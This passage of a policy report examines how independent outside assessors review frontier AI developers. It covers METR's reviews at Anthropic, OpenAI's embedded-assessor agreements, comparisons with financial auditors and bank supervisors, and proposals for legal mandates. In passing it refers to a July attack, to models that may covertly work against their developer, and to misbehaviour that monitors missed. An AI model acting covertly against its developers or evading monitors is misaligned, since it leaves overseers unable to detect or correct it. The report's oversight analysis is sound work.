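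Anthropic had the right to veto METR's review or remove any part of it. Anthropic removed nothing, and Jurkovic and colleagues did not change their conclusions. But a veto makes it harder to judge a company from the published reviews of it, because the public might never hear about a review the company had blocked.

Anthropic had announced better terms by the time the review appeared. On 15 October, six METR staff got nearly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment team, along with company hardware and workspace. Anthropic cannot veto publication of their risk analysis, according to *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (春夏冬, 2026), a Japanese news report.

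A company can withhold much of the evidence behind an outside assessment even if it cannot veto the assessment. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to keep confidential information from speeding up other developers. METR could still share its main conclusions about risk and list the important evidence it could not discuss.

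In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published the same day, METR agreed that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's July models were low, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. Readers have to take much of METR's reasoning on trust.

### OpenAI's embedded assessors

An embedded assessor is an outside evaluator who works inside a developer with access to its models and records. Apollo Research, which studies whether models deceive their developers, called for embedded assessors in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026). It argued that testing finished models could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development.

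Sam Altman promised independent evaluators "employee-like access" on 12 September, after Anthropic made a similar commitment. On 16 November, OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*.

| Assessor | What it will examine | Some of the terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developer during training, testing or internal use, and whether OpenAI would notice | Six people for four months, with two public reports |
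| Goodfire | The internal workings of models during training | Findings mainly for OpenAI's researchers, with some publication |
| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and later its monitoring | METR sets its own priorities within the agreed access |
| Transluce | OpenAI's own tests of alignment | Six weeks on site from early December |

These projects could catch problems like those that preceded the July attack, especially METR's search for bad behaviour that OpenAI's monitors missed. But as announced, none focuses on who may stop a test or how a warning reaches the board. OpenAI's plans had seemed broader in September. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the company wanted assessors to check whether teams had followed the conditions of their safety cases. That check would have been useful on 27 June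 if the team running the test had written a safety case.

If someone OpenAI has not approved in advance approaches Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). This rule would keep an employee without that approval from privately discussing concerns about an alert with an assessor.

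Apollo also cannot publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions (Mowshowitz, 2026, *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*). OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence, but it cannot request a removal simply because a finding is unfavourable.

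Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a stricter limit on publication. Transluce will have access to at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but it cannot publish results about such models. The prototype behind most of the July attack was an internal model, so if Transluce found a similar problem in that model's successor, it could not publish the finding. The board's Safety and Security Committee would still learn of the problem, because it will receive the full, unredacted findings.

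The committee also helps settle disputes about access or redactions. Transluce must first raise a disagreement with its contact at OpenAI, and can then take it to executives and the committee. If that fails, Transluce can contact the committee directly, so it can reach directors without relying on managers to pass on a message.

OpenAI's protocols include disclosure of conflicts of interest, as well as cooling-off periods, which usually delay moves between an assessor and the company it assesses. The field is small enough that conflicts are likely. Balesni helped found Apollo before joining OpenAI. METR grew out of a research centre founded by Paul Christiano, who joined the OpenAI Foundation's board in September. Mowshowitz cites a press report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. Readers need to know about these ties, though none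 of them shows that an assessor will be lenient with OpenAI.

Several safety researchers told NPR that the programme falls short of what Altman promised. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, said that only two of the assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to employees and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded assessments exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to more people, and that it expects to deepen these relationships. Transluce says its access is not "employee-like", but it and OpenAI plan a fuller assessment in early 2027, after the pilot.

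### How independent are they, compared with a financial auditor?

Companies pay the auditors who check their accounts, so being paid by a company does not by itself rule out independence. Since 2002, US law has required a committee of independent directors at each listed company, rather than its managers, to appoint the auditor, set its fee and oversee its work. Congress passed that law after the collapse of Enron, which had paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, about $25 million for the audit and $27 million for other work in 2000.

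The table compares those rules with the terms of Transluce's pilot.

| Question | Auditor of a US listed company | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Who appoints it? | The directors' audit committee | OpenAI and Transluce agreed on the pilot, and OpenAI approves the individual staff |
| Who pays? | The company, at a fee the committee sets | OpenAI covers computing and equipment, but Transluce takes no fee |
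| Who can dismiss it? | The audit committee, and the company must tell investors within four business days | The published terms do not say; the pilot ends after six weeks |
| Who decides what it sees? | The auditor decides what evidence it needs, and can withhold its opinion if it does not get it | OpenAI decides on requests for more access, and Transluce can report refusals |
| To whom does it report? | The audit committee and investors | The Safety and Security Committee in full, and the public with some information removed |

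Transluce is most like an auditor in how it reports, and less like one in how it is appointed and what it can access, which OpenAI mostly controls. OpenAI could make the role more like an auditor's by having the Safety and Security Committee choose the assessors and approve any decision to end their work early. That would help less than it sounds, because all but two of the Foundation's eleven directors, Christiano and Zico Kolter, also sit on the board of the business, according to *OpenAI Report Card*, a critical advocacy page.

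Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR would fail an accountant's test of independence. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to people at AI companies, and its office is in a research centre that also hosts AI company staff. These ties could make an assessor reluctant to criticise, though they did not stop METR from doing so in its October review.

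Gyges's other objection, that Anthropic can revoke METR's authority, is harder to answer, because even an assessor with perfect integrity can lose its access after an unwelcome report.

Assessors also lack an equivalent of the detailed accounting rules that auditors use. No such rules set out how strong a sandbox must be or how many missed alerts are too many, so an assessor often has to judge a company against its own claims.

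### Should the law require outside evaluators?

The commitments in the White House accord are not enforceable. Koch et al. note that President Trump called them "morally binding". California's legislators removed a requirement for independent audits from SB 53 before passing it. Europe's Code of Practice calls for independent outside evaluation of the most capable models, with exceptions, but companies choose whether to sign it.

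Some developers are now asking for legal requirements. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposes requiring risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators inside the leading developers, and letting the government block risky training. A developer would also have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause.

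After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI wrote to California's governor, Gavin Newsom, asking for stronger rules under SB 53, including shutdown controls and independent audits, according to *OpenAI Report Card*. Altman has also argued for a federal framework based on safety cases, Constantin reports.

David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning that companies bend regulation to serve themselves, Axios reported in December. Regulation could favor large developers, for example, by imposing costs that smaller ones would struggle to cover. If a permanent team of evaluators cost $5 million a year, that would be 0.01% of revenue for a company that takes in $50 billion, but 10% for one that takes in $50 million. A law could avoid most of this problem by covering only the largest developers.

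Large companies could also shape the standards, for instance by persuading legislators to let developers write the safety claims that evaluators test. Or they could support a weak federal law that overrides stronger state ones. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, makes this criticism of a leaked draft bill from Anthropic. He thought the bill was not clearly better than no bill, because it would have displaced so much state law.

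These are good reasons to scrutinize any rules the companies propose, but weaker reasons to keep the voluntary system. Developers have even more influence under that system because they pick their assessors and can negotiate the scope, access and redactions with them.

In September, Amodei compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks. Bank supervisors have a much stronger position because they work for the government, they have a legal right to see records, and the bank cannot remove them. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises US national banks, gets most of its money from fees on the banks it supervises. Developers could similarly pay for evaluators without choosing them.

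Even supervisors with legal powers can fail to use them. The Federal Reserve's review of the 2023 collapse of Silicon Valley Bank found that supervisors had identified the bank's weaknesses but had not done enough to make it fix them quickly. OpenAI's on-call staff were in a similar position on 27 June. Apollo Research warns in *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) that embedded assessments may achieve little if their findings have little influence on developers' decisions. If a test could harm outsiders within days, an evaluator would need the power to stop it, or immediate access to someone who has that power and must respond.
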